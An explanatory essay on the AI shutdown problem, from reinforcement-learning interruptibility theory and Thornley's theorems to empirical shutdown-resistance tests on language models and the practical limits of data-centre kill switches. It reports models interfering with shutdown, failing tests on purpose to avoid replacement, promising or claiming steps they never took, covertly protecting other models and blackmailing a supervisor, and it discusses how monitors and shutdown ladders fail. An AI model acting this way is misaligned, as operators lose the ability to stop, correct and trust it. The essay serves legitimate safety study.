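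The results for Q-learning and Sarsa hold only in the long run, in a finite world where the agent can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action. If people stopped it every time it reached a certain place, it could not keep trying every action. The theory therefore requires that the button sometimes has no effect while the agent is learning, with the chance that it works rising towards 100 per cent.

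*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a test. An agent crosses a small grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 at the goal. On the way it must pass a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the run ends after 100 steps. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruptions. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour adds 4, an agent that presses the button always earns 36. An agent that leaves the button alone earns either 40 or about −100, for an average of about −30. Of the two learning methods tested, A2C learned to disable the interruptions, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

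Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested more methods on a version of this grid. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the button alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled the interruptions, and so did an evolutionary method that keeps whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The difference depends on whether a method counts the forced actions when it works out what an action is worth. Researchers had previously thought it depended on whether a method can learn about one way of behaving while following another, as Q-learning can, but the modified Sarsa cannot do this and still leaves the button alone.

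An agent that ignores people overriding its actions will also ignore damage that has the same effect, unless its designers classify the two differently. Langlois and Everitt also tested agents on a grid with a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Depending on the training method, the agent either left its off-switch alone but drank the whisky, or avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

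An agent's failure to account for oversight can also be useful. In another test, a supervisor inspected how the agent would behave in a simulation before letting it work. The agent trained with the evolutionary method learned to behave well only in the simulation. The Q-learning agent cheated in the simulation too, so the supervisor caught it every time and could see that the reward needed fixing.

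Newspapers described the 2016 work as Google's "big red button" for dangerous AI. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this misleading, because installing a kill switch is easy and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. The 2016 work also leaves out much of what worries people about capable agents. The coffee robot had never experienced a shutdown, but it predicted that one would keep it from getting the coffee. The idealised agent of 2016 also plans ahead, but it ignores interruptions because its designers exclude them from the world it plans for. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such agents as pursuing a hypothetical objective. An agent that learns about its operators from other sources, such as text, may well plan for real interruptions.

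An agent that never expects to be interrupted will not prepare for it. But if its owners switch it off every night at two o'clock, it should first put down whatever it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong thought that preparing for scheduled shutdowns might need a completely different solution. They also left open whether methods that adjust behaviour directly, without calculating the value of each action, can be safely interruptible. AI companies now rely heavily on such methods to train language models with rewards.

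### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which assumptions about an agent make it interfere with its shutdown button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Unlike the 2015 version, this definition does not require the agent to repair the button or to build only obedient successors.

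His first theorem is that an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the future without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the future with one. This sounds obvious, but the proof needs six premises:

- The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
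- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between two outcomes that it likes equally.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

An agent could still avoid the problem if it had no preference between the two futures, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference. For example, an agent that finds facts might shut down early or late, and find between 0 and 5 facts in either case. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the agent likes 3 facts with an early shutdown exactly as much as 3 facts with a late one, it must prefer 4 facts with a late shutdown to both. Each early outcome can therefore tie with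 at most one late outcome, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

The theorem requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or likes both exactly equally. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music would probably still be undecided if the law firm offered another £100 a year, whereas someone who liked both careers exactly equally would then choose law.

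The third theorem covers tampering that costs the agent something. Suppose it prefers finding 5 facts on Monday and 5 on Tuesday to finding 5 on Monday and shutting down before Tuesday. Suppose it is also patient enough to give up 1 fact on Monday for 2 extra on Tuesday. Then

4 and 7 is better than 5 and 5, which is better than 5 and a shutdown

so it will give up a fact on Monday if that keeps it running on Tuesday. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Patience also makes an agent useful for long projects, so designers face a trade-off between usefulness and safety.

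The shutdown problem may still have a solution, but these results imply that a safe agent must break at least one of their premises. Dropping the premise that the agent can think one step ahead would make it useless. Utility indifference breaks the premise that other available options make no difference, and has the flaws already described. Designers could train an agent to dislike tampering for its own sake, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was broad and strong enough, given how poorly people can explain what trained systems do. He chose instead to drop the premise that the agent's preferences are complete.

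### Comparing only runs of equal length

Under Thornley's proposal, the agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers 5 facts to 4 if it shuts down early in both cases, and 10 to 9 if it shuts down late in both. It has no preference between 5 facts early and 10 facts late. This lack of preference has to be a gap rather than a tie, or the second theorem would apply.

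Suppose the agent will find 5 facts if somebody presses the button early and 10 if nobody does, with an even chance of each. By spending the time it takes to find one fact, it can cut the chance of a press to 1 per cent. For an agent that adds everything up,

leave the button alone: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5

guard the button: 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.95

so it guards the button. An agent of Thornley's kind compares early shutdowns with early shutdowns, where guarding gives 4 facts instead of 5, and late ones with late ones, where it gives 9 instead of 10. If it follows the further rule of choosing whatever does better at each length, it leaves the button alone. By the same reasoning it would presumably not spend even a minute repairing a broken button, since that costs it something at each length too. This is the old flaw of utility indifference, although the narrower definition of the problem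 no longer counts it as a failure.

Thornley and several co-authors have trained simple agents to behave like this. Thorstad describes the latest version, by Cullen and colleagues (2026). An agent moves around a grid collecting coins until it shuts down, and it can step on a button that postpones the shutdown. As the name "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories" suggests, the training reward discourages the agent from settling on one length. The researchers then score the agent on two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coins it collects, given how long it runs. Neutrality measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

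neutrality = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, one that picks the longer run 90 per cent of the time scores 0.47, and one that always picks it scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

This is good evidence that training can produce the pattern in a small grid. But a neutral agent in that grid still postpones its shutdown about half the time, because stepping on the button that delays shutdown does not count against it. Neutrality removes the agent's reason to give something up for a longer run, but the agent may still take a longer run when it loses nothing by doing so.

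A neutral agent can also score high on usefulness while collecting far fewer coins than it could. Suppose a grid has 1 coin within reach on a short run and 10 on a long one. An agent that always takes the long run collects 10, while a neutral agent, which takes each run half the time, collects 5.5 on average. Both get full marks for usefulness because each collects every coin it can in the time it has. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long run increases the loss without limit, which Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. He compares the neutral agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept his money. The man overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent overlooks its own influence on how long it runs.

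The comparison is fair, but the agent is designed to ignore its influence over its own shutdown. If it took full account of that influence, it would have the same reason as the coffee robot to resist being switched off. The loss also arises only when the agent controls how long it runs, and an operator who wants all 10 coins can postpone the shutdown. How much the loss matters in practice depends on how often a useful agent has to protect its own running time without asking anyone.

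### Making shutdown the goal

Designers could give the agent the goal of being switched off, rather than making it indifferent to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend this idea in *Shutdown seeking AI*, and Conitzer develops a version of it. The agent's main goal is to shut itself down quickly and without side effects. If it fails at that, its second goal is to be helpful. Designers then make shutting down difficult, but only up to a point.

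In Conitzer's design, the agent sits inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. The outer one is as strong as people can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple off-switch just outside it. Any ability that would worry the designers should also give the agent a quick way to reach the switch. For example, if they fear that the agent might gain unrestricted internet access, they set up a website that shuts the agent down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the agent so. The agent keeps working while it is too weak to reach the switch, and turns itself off if it becomes dangerously capable.

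Most remote stops depend on someone noticing that the system has become dangerous and being willing to stop it. If this approach worked, it would remove that weakness, because the agent would recognize the danger and shut itself down.

The danger is that an agent that wants to be off may threaten or alarm people until they press the button, as in the reversed example, where shutting down was worth 10 and work only 4. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this objection. According to Conitzer, they discuss offering the agent access to the button in exchange for completing tasks. That should help as long as honest work is the easier way to get shut down, but it would help less if the agent found it easier to frighten its operators.

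Conitzer lists other ways for the plan to go wrong. The agent might shut itself down in a way that destroys a great deal else. It might first build other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or reshape its surroundings so that its attempt cannot fail. It might waste its time trying to escape. People might come to depend on it for years before it found a way to shut itself down.

Conitzer also tries to state what a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to reach the switch. Designers must test an AI between those two levels before they build a more capable one, and that AI must use the switch at once. People must then stop building stronger systems. If all these conditions hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous AI. The requirement to stop looks the hardest to meet, because a company whose expensive product keeps turning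 itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Each time it does so, an AI needs more ability to reach the switch. Conitzer proposes the idea as an addition to other safeguards and says it should not make anyone confident enough to rush ahead.

### Whether the problem is as hard as it looks

In June 2026 the philosopher David Thorstad questioned whether researchers have shown that the problem is difficult, at least in the cases that matter most. He changes Thornley's definition in three ways. Shutdown requests can take any form, not only a button press. The agent has to comply only in specified circumstances. It may also encourage people to shut it down, which Thorstad sees no reason to forbid when its own actions would otherwise lead to disaster. He then focuses on the circumstances that arguments about existential risk depend on, where the agent's actions would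 cause human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. The catastrophic shutdown problem is his name for the task of designing a competent agent that shuts down in these cases.

This weakens the usual argument that an agent will resist shutdown to preserve itself. Staying on may help an agent with one of its goals, but it may have many goals, and a catastrophe would ruin a good number of them.

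Thorstad answers Thornley's first theorem with the example of his dog. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than drop it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to do so and does. He argues that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Once people have asked, an agent that respects their wishes will no longer be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, so one of the theorem's six premises fails.

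Thornley could accept nearly all of this, because his theorems are meant to identify which premises a safe agent must break. He and Thorstad disagree about how easily training will produce an agent that breaks this premise. Thornley thinks nobody could verify that an agent's aversion to tampering was strong enough. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion into an agent only if it would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop, which is a much stronger claim than saying it will sometimes fail to do what people want.

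He makes a similar point about Krakovna and Kramár's argument that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Their model assumes that every goal consistent with the agent's training is equally likely, so training teaches the agent nothing about unfamiliar situations. Real systems generalise better. He writes, for example, that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

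Thorstad concludes that the existing arguments need substantial extra assumptions to show that the catastrophic shutdown problem is hard, though he does not claim it is easy. He also concludes that designers should know how likely an agent is to resist shutdown before they accept a large loss of performance to prevent it. He makes a good case that the theorems alone cannot support a forecast of disaster.

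Thorstad's narrower definition doesn't fit well with how people use a stop command, though. Operators rarely know whether they are facing a catastrophe. A range safety officer may be right to destroy a rocket that is 99 per cent likely to be harmless, and that works only because the rocket always obeys. An agent could meet Thorstad's definition by complying whenever a catastrophe was coming and refusing the rest of the time. Its operators, who cannot tell the two situations apart, would not know whether a refusal meant that they or the agent had made a mistake.

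## Shutdown tests on language models

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models resist shutdown, because theorems cannot establish how often a real system will do so. A language model works as an agent when a program lets it run commands on a computer, feeds back the results and repeats this until the task is done. Researchers can give such an agent a task, announce a shutdown halfway through and record what happens. They call it shutdown resistance if the model prevents the shutdown, whatever the cause.

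An operator can usually stop a model by ending the program or cutting the power, whether or not the model cooperates. Shutdown tests therefore matter most where stopping the model depends on its cooperation, or where it has enough access to the computer to interfere with the shutdown.

### A shutdown notice in a maths test

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, which it requested one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on answering.

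Thorstad reports that when the instructions did not mention shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. A line in the user's message telling them to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the message added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent only when the message put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

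The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers usually put standing instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. Companies generally want models to give this text more weight, but the models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was there. The highest rate of interference despite an explicit instruction was 97 per cent. This figure presumably comes from trials that used the system prompt, since it is well above Grok 4's 72 per cent.

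Schlatter and colleagues put the true value of that 97 per cent between 96 and 98, a range that takes roughly 1,100 trials to establish. But this precision applies only to one task and one wording. Thorstad objects to generalising from a single task in which resistance did no harm, and adds that most of the resistance came from one model. He thinks the results for the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. His reading is fair for the trials with the clearest instructions, but it is less reassuring for an operator who didn't foresee the shutdown and so never wrote the instruction.

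### What clearer instructions changed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports these results, each from 1,000 runs:

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was up against | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the instructions | 7% |
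| An instruction to comply if a shutdown notice came | 84% |
| A statement that shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent failure rate makes the model's behaviour look worse than it was. The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including when the model tried to save its work first. The model would also have lost all its answers by obeying, since it had not yet handed them in. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the job or at least not losing its progress.

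The successful instructions also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore come from explaining the procedure rather than from making clear that shutdown took priority. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but these did not remove resistance in every model. Its wording worked less well than the DeepMind team's when that team ran both in its own version of the test. The two groups' results don't really contradict each other, because DeepMind found a wording that worked on three models, which did not include Grok 4. A thousand runs without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the team does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

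The team concluded that the test was better evidence of accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to unintended harm, than of models pursuing their own goals. Google DeepMind still takes the second possibility seriously, and in September 2025 it added the risk of a model blocking its own shutdown to its safety framework, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

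### Self-preservation or unfinished work

The DeepMind results fit a drive to finish the task much better than a drive to survive. If Gemini had resisted because it valued its own survival, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more, and finishing the maths should have made little difference. On that reading, the model sometimes put the task ahead of shutdown because ambiguous instructions gave it two orders without ranking them. Schlatter and colleagues did find that telling models they would never run again modestly increased interference, but only in models that already interfered.

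One reader of the DeepMind write-up objected that the theory predicts a drive to finish the task, as with the coffee robot. On this view, the models had worked out that a shutdown would interfere with their task, but gave more weight to a clear order. One of the researchers replied that following instructions, plus narrow reasoning about the task at hand, was enough to explain the results. He agreed that training might also produce a more general tendency to avoid shutdown, but no longer counted this test as evidence for one. Both seem right. The results are evidence against a survival instinct in these models, but they don't refute the coffee argument, and a model with a longer and vaguer task might be harder to instruct.

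*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the motives more carefully than earlier tests. A simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistakes. The agent learns from its own checks what it will lose by making the right decision, and the person then leaves the matter to the agent. Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, agents showed self-preservation in 26 per cent of conversations. This includes agents that protested and then complied, but in 70 per cent of those cases the agent never took the step the person needed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 64 per cent.

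The agents gave their own fate as the reason in 37 per cent of these cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. These may not have been their real reasons, but different changes to the agents' situation affected how often they gave each one. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of all conversations, while those in which it cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the task cases roughly halved and the others did not change.

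Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that differ only in who bears the cost:

| Decision | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take a short knowledge test | 24% failed on purpose when a high score meant replacement and deletion | 5% when the score had no such consequence |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% showed self-preservation when the memory held a free clinic's only notes | 10% when it did not |
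| Make a cost cut | 51% resisted when the cut removed the agent | 64% when it removed an ordinary tool |

The knowledge test is the best evidence so far that some models act to protect themselves, because no unfinished task explains the difference. The other two pairs are evidence against self-protection, because an agent that resists losing a tool as readily as it resists its own shutdown is probably protecting its work.

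These tests are also relevant to the design of off-switches. When agents had to carry out the step themselves, they blocked it in 82 per cent of the self-preservation cases, mostly by agreeing to it and then never doing it. When the step was scheduled to go ahead by default, agents objected slightly more often but blocked it in fewer than half of the cases. A timer has the same advantage over a command. Checking what an agent writes is not enough, because in 35 per cent of the self-preservation cases the agent promised to take the step and didn't, and in another 9 per cent it claimed to have done so already.

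Some of these results may overstate the models' self-preservation. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61 per cent of its conversations, but in 43 per cent of those it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but many operators would prefer an agent that asked again before deleting itself.

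### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

The models in Palisade's study now have successors, and a fixed test can leak into the training data of new models. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) deals with both problems by turning existing recordings of agents at work into tests. Each test replays a recording up to some point, inserts a shutdown request and records how the model responds. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm whether the request comes from its operator. A model that ignores the request and keeps working also fails.

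The requests came in six versions, from a plain order to stop to a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its computing budget. Biyani and colleagues inserted each at ten points in 150 recordings and tested seven models, which makes

7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests

The recordings came from two standard benchmarks, one for fixing software bugs and one for command-line work, and from real conversations between developers and coding agents. The table gives the percentage of requests after which the model did not stop. In the tests shown in the last column, the models could not check who had sent the request.

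| Model | Bug fixing | Command line | Real conversations | Command line, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 |

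With the signature check, most of these rates are far below Palisade's. Grok 4.6 failed to stop on at most 0.4 per cent of requests, whereas Grok 4 had resisted in 72 per cent of trials even after an instruction to comply. Newer models may well be more compliant, but the tests also differ. Here the models received a direct order to stop and had no access to a shutdown mechanism.

Small rates still matter to anyone who runs many agents. At the rates in the table, if an operator told 10,000 copies of a model doing command-line work to stop, about 30 would carry on if the model were GPT-5.6-Sol, and about 1,170 if it were Qwen.

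The last column suggests that much of the apparent resistance is uncertainty about who is asking. Fable 5's failure rate rose from zero to 23 per cent without the signature check. Such caution is partly reasonable, because an agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues also gave each model 32 false requests without a signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Range engineers face the same trade-off between missing real commands and acting on false ones when they decide how to connect two receivers. A reliable way to verify requests should reduce both kinds of error.

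In the real conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. The models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other failures look more like clumsiness. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the real conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

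*ShutdownMod* covers only part of what a working stop requires. A model that talked its operator out of sending a request would get a perfect score, and a reply that accepts the shutdown does not prove that the program has ended permanently. The models also had only the goals set by their tasks, and an agent that had learned some other goal in training might resist more.

### Models that protect other models

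Companies increasingly use one model to supervise another, but this catches faults only if the supervisor reports them. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes a test of seven models by computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. They gave each model a task at a fictional company that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown, such as grading that model's work or managing the files that held its weights. Nobody asked the supervising models to prevent the shutdown, but all seven did so at least some of the time.

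Google's Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the other model's shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had worked well together. Even after a bad working relationship, every model showed some protective behaviour. Most acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task on the grounds that the other model deserved an appeal. Information about another model also changed how some models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own in 31 per cent of trials with another model present and in 1 per cent without one.

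An unfinished task does not explain the behavior well, because completing the assigned task would bring about the shutdown. Google DeepMind had reported in March 2026 that scheming against shutdown almost disappeared once researchers removed language stressing how important the model's goal was. Dawn Song, who led the Californian research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language and that the team did not know the cause. The team's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns copied from training data, a rule against harming others that the model applies too widely, and a real motive to preserve models. Claude Haiku 4.5's talk of harm and appeals fits the third explanation fairly well, but a model's own account of its behavior is weak evidence.

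Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in different scenarios. When a person asked an agent to shut down a related agent, such as another copy of the same model, the first agent intervened directly in 70 per cent of the cases in which it showed self-preservation.

Models may also shield each other from retraining. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to judge whether a Claude model had followed its orders. It had refused on ethical grounds in every conversation, so the correct answer was always "no". When the prompt warned that answering "no" would train the refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "yes" 86 per cent of the time. When "yes" was the answer that would train them out, it gave that answer only 17 per cent of the time. Four models from other companies, given the first warning, were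 wrong 1 to 14 per cent of the time. But the refusals concerned surveillance and distress in AI systems, subjects that Claude models treat as morally important, so the comparison between companies is not fair. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7 per cent, though it then often declined to answer.

### Whether the models could tell

All these experiments used staged settings, and a model that recognises one may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, a model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Zhang and colleagues cite the result for Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed the supervisor in 55 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested. For that model, a test it recognised would have missed most of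 the blackmail. Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on these blackmail tests.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have interfered with shutdown because it treated the shutdown notice as a puzzle and interference as what the examiner wanted. In 89 per cent of the cases in which it failed to comply after an instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning included the question of whether the notice was part of the real challenge. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, telling the agents that they were being evaluated lowered self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent, so suspicion of a test was probably not the main cause for those models.

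Disguising the tests better helps to some extent. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark recordings scored at least 0.95 on average. The real conversations with the shutdown request included scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of genuine use, which scored 0.81. However, the judges were different models from the ones being tested, which might have noticed more.

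As language models improve, they more often suspect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore did not consider its low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. The card's alignment section reports no test of shutdown itself. The closest test measures whether an agent trying to finish a task looks for a way around a warning or a refusal of access. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

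An agent's behaviour in one staged setting is also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of self-preservation in *SurvAIval*, at 64 per cent, but in *ShutdownMod* it failed to stop on only about 1 per cent or fewer of the requests when it could check the sender. The most likely reason is that *SurvAIval* leaves the decision to the agent, while *ShutdownMod* gives it an order. If so, an operator would do better to order a shutdown than to ask the agent for its judgement.

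*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality, not of how likely the behaviour is. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that any responsible study could provide them for the most dangerous behaviours, because a fully realistic test would give the model a real chance to do harm.

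## Shutting down an AI model that runs in data centres

Shutdown tests measure whether a model stops when asked. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it without asking, by cutting off its computing power. This is harder when the model runs on somebody else's computers, or when nobody knows which computers it is running on.

### When the developer controls the servers

A language model runs only when it receives a request. Each time an agent needs to choose its next step, a program sends the work so far to a server that holds the model's weights, and the server sends back text. Whoever controls that server can stop the agent by refusing the next request.

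OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company uses to track every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. Once somebody decides to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how a job is stopped. The monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, which marks the job as ended. When the job next requests output, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request.

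The 35-second delay comes from caching. Servers apparently store a recent permission and reuse it for a short time instead of checking with Control Room at every request, so a job can keep running until the permission expires. A model that writes 100 words a second could write 3,500 more before it stops. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it works again. The permission is therefore a keep-alive signal. OpenAI can presumably tolerate some false stops because interrupting an experiment wastes time and money but does not cut off customers. Its public services run on a separate, more centralised system, which the company says it can already take offline in an emergency.

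A second AI model does much of the monitoring. It reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either alerts staff or pauses the job itself. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Like a rocket's on-board destruct unit, the monitor can act faster than people. But it has to interpret text, while the destruct unit compares positions with fixed limits. Some models have also shielded other models from shutdown in tests.

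Refusing requests prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones, such as sending a message. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, therefore combines monitoring with other safeguards, including sandboxes that contain models during research.

Vermeer doubts that a worldwide shutdown is possible, but he told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. He said security tools could also isolate a system if defenders know where it is running.

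### Six rungs, from monitoring to the power grid

A model can leave its developer's control in quite ordinary ways. A developer may license its weights to another company, for instance, which then runs the model on rented machines. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, asked how the US authorities could stop a model in such a case. They arranged the options as a ladder, on which each rung is generally less precise and more costly than the one before:

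| Rung | Action | Who has to act | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
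| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force other companies to cut the data centre's network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, and firms that rent out data centre space | Many private companies have to act, and legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut the electricity supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

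Only the developer, its customers and its suppliers can act on the first three rungs, and they can do so within seconds or minutes if they are willing. From the fourth rung on, somebody has to persuade or compel a company that may have had no part in building the model. A court order could force an unwilling data centre operator to comply, but it would take time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials would have a quick, lawful way to cut an escaped system's power.

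Cutting the grid power to a data centre would also do little until the backup supply ran out or somebody went to the site and switched it off. Data centres have their own backup supplies so that they can survive a power cut, and in two recent events these kept sites running after they lost their grid connection.

Finding the right site may be harder still. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the places that could run an escaped copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have produced it. Each additional copy also makes a complete stop less likely. Suppose a stop works on any one copy 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With 100 copies, the chance that it stops them all is

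0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and even if it met the rocket ranges' standard of 0.999 for each copy, the chance would be only about 90 per cent.

Speed matters as well. If a system can start up somewhere else, a stop works only when

time to notice + time to decide + time to cut it off < time to start up elsewhere

If a system needs an hour to move, a 35-second halt would stop it in time, but a court order would come far too late. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown. They therefore limit their analysis to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware.

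In their example, a medium-sized company builds an agent from a leading developer's licensed weights and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks the agent gains access to the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. The licence limits what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no means of stopping the agent. The company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The first three rungs have all failed, even though nobody has refused to help and the machines are in an ordinary commercial building.

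### When the failures come together

A ladder with six rungs seems safe because all six would have to fail. If each failed in 1 incident out of 5, independently of the others, the chance of losing all six would be

0.2⁶ = 0.000064, or about 1 in 16,000

Colgan and colleagues think this kind of reasoning fails when a system resists being stopped. They say the upper rungs can fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has compromised the developer's tools, or because people cannot agree in time that the situation is serious enough. A capable system could cause any of these by deceiving or pressuring the people responsible, so several could happen at once.

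Suppose the system works against the stop in 5 incidents out of 100, and that each rung then fails 90 per cent of the time. In the other 95, each still fails 20 per cent of the time. The chance of losing all six is now

0.95 × 0.2⁶ + 0.05 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.027, or about 1 in 38

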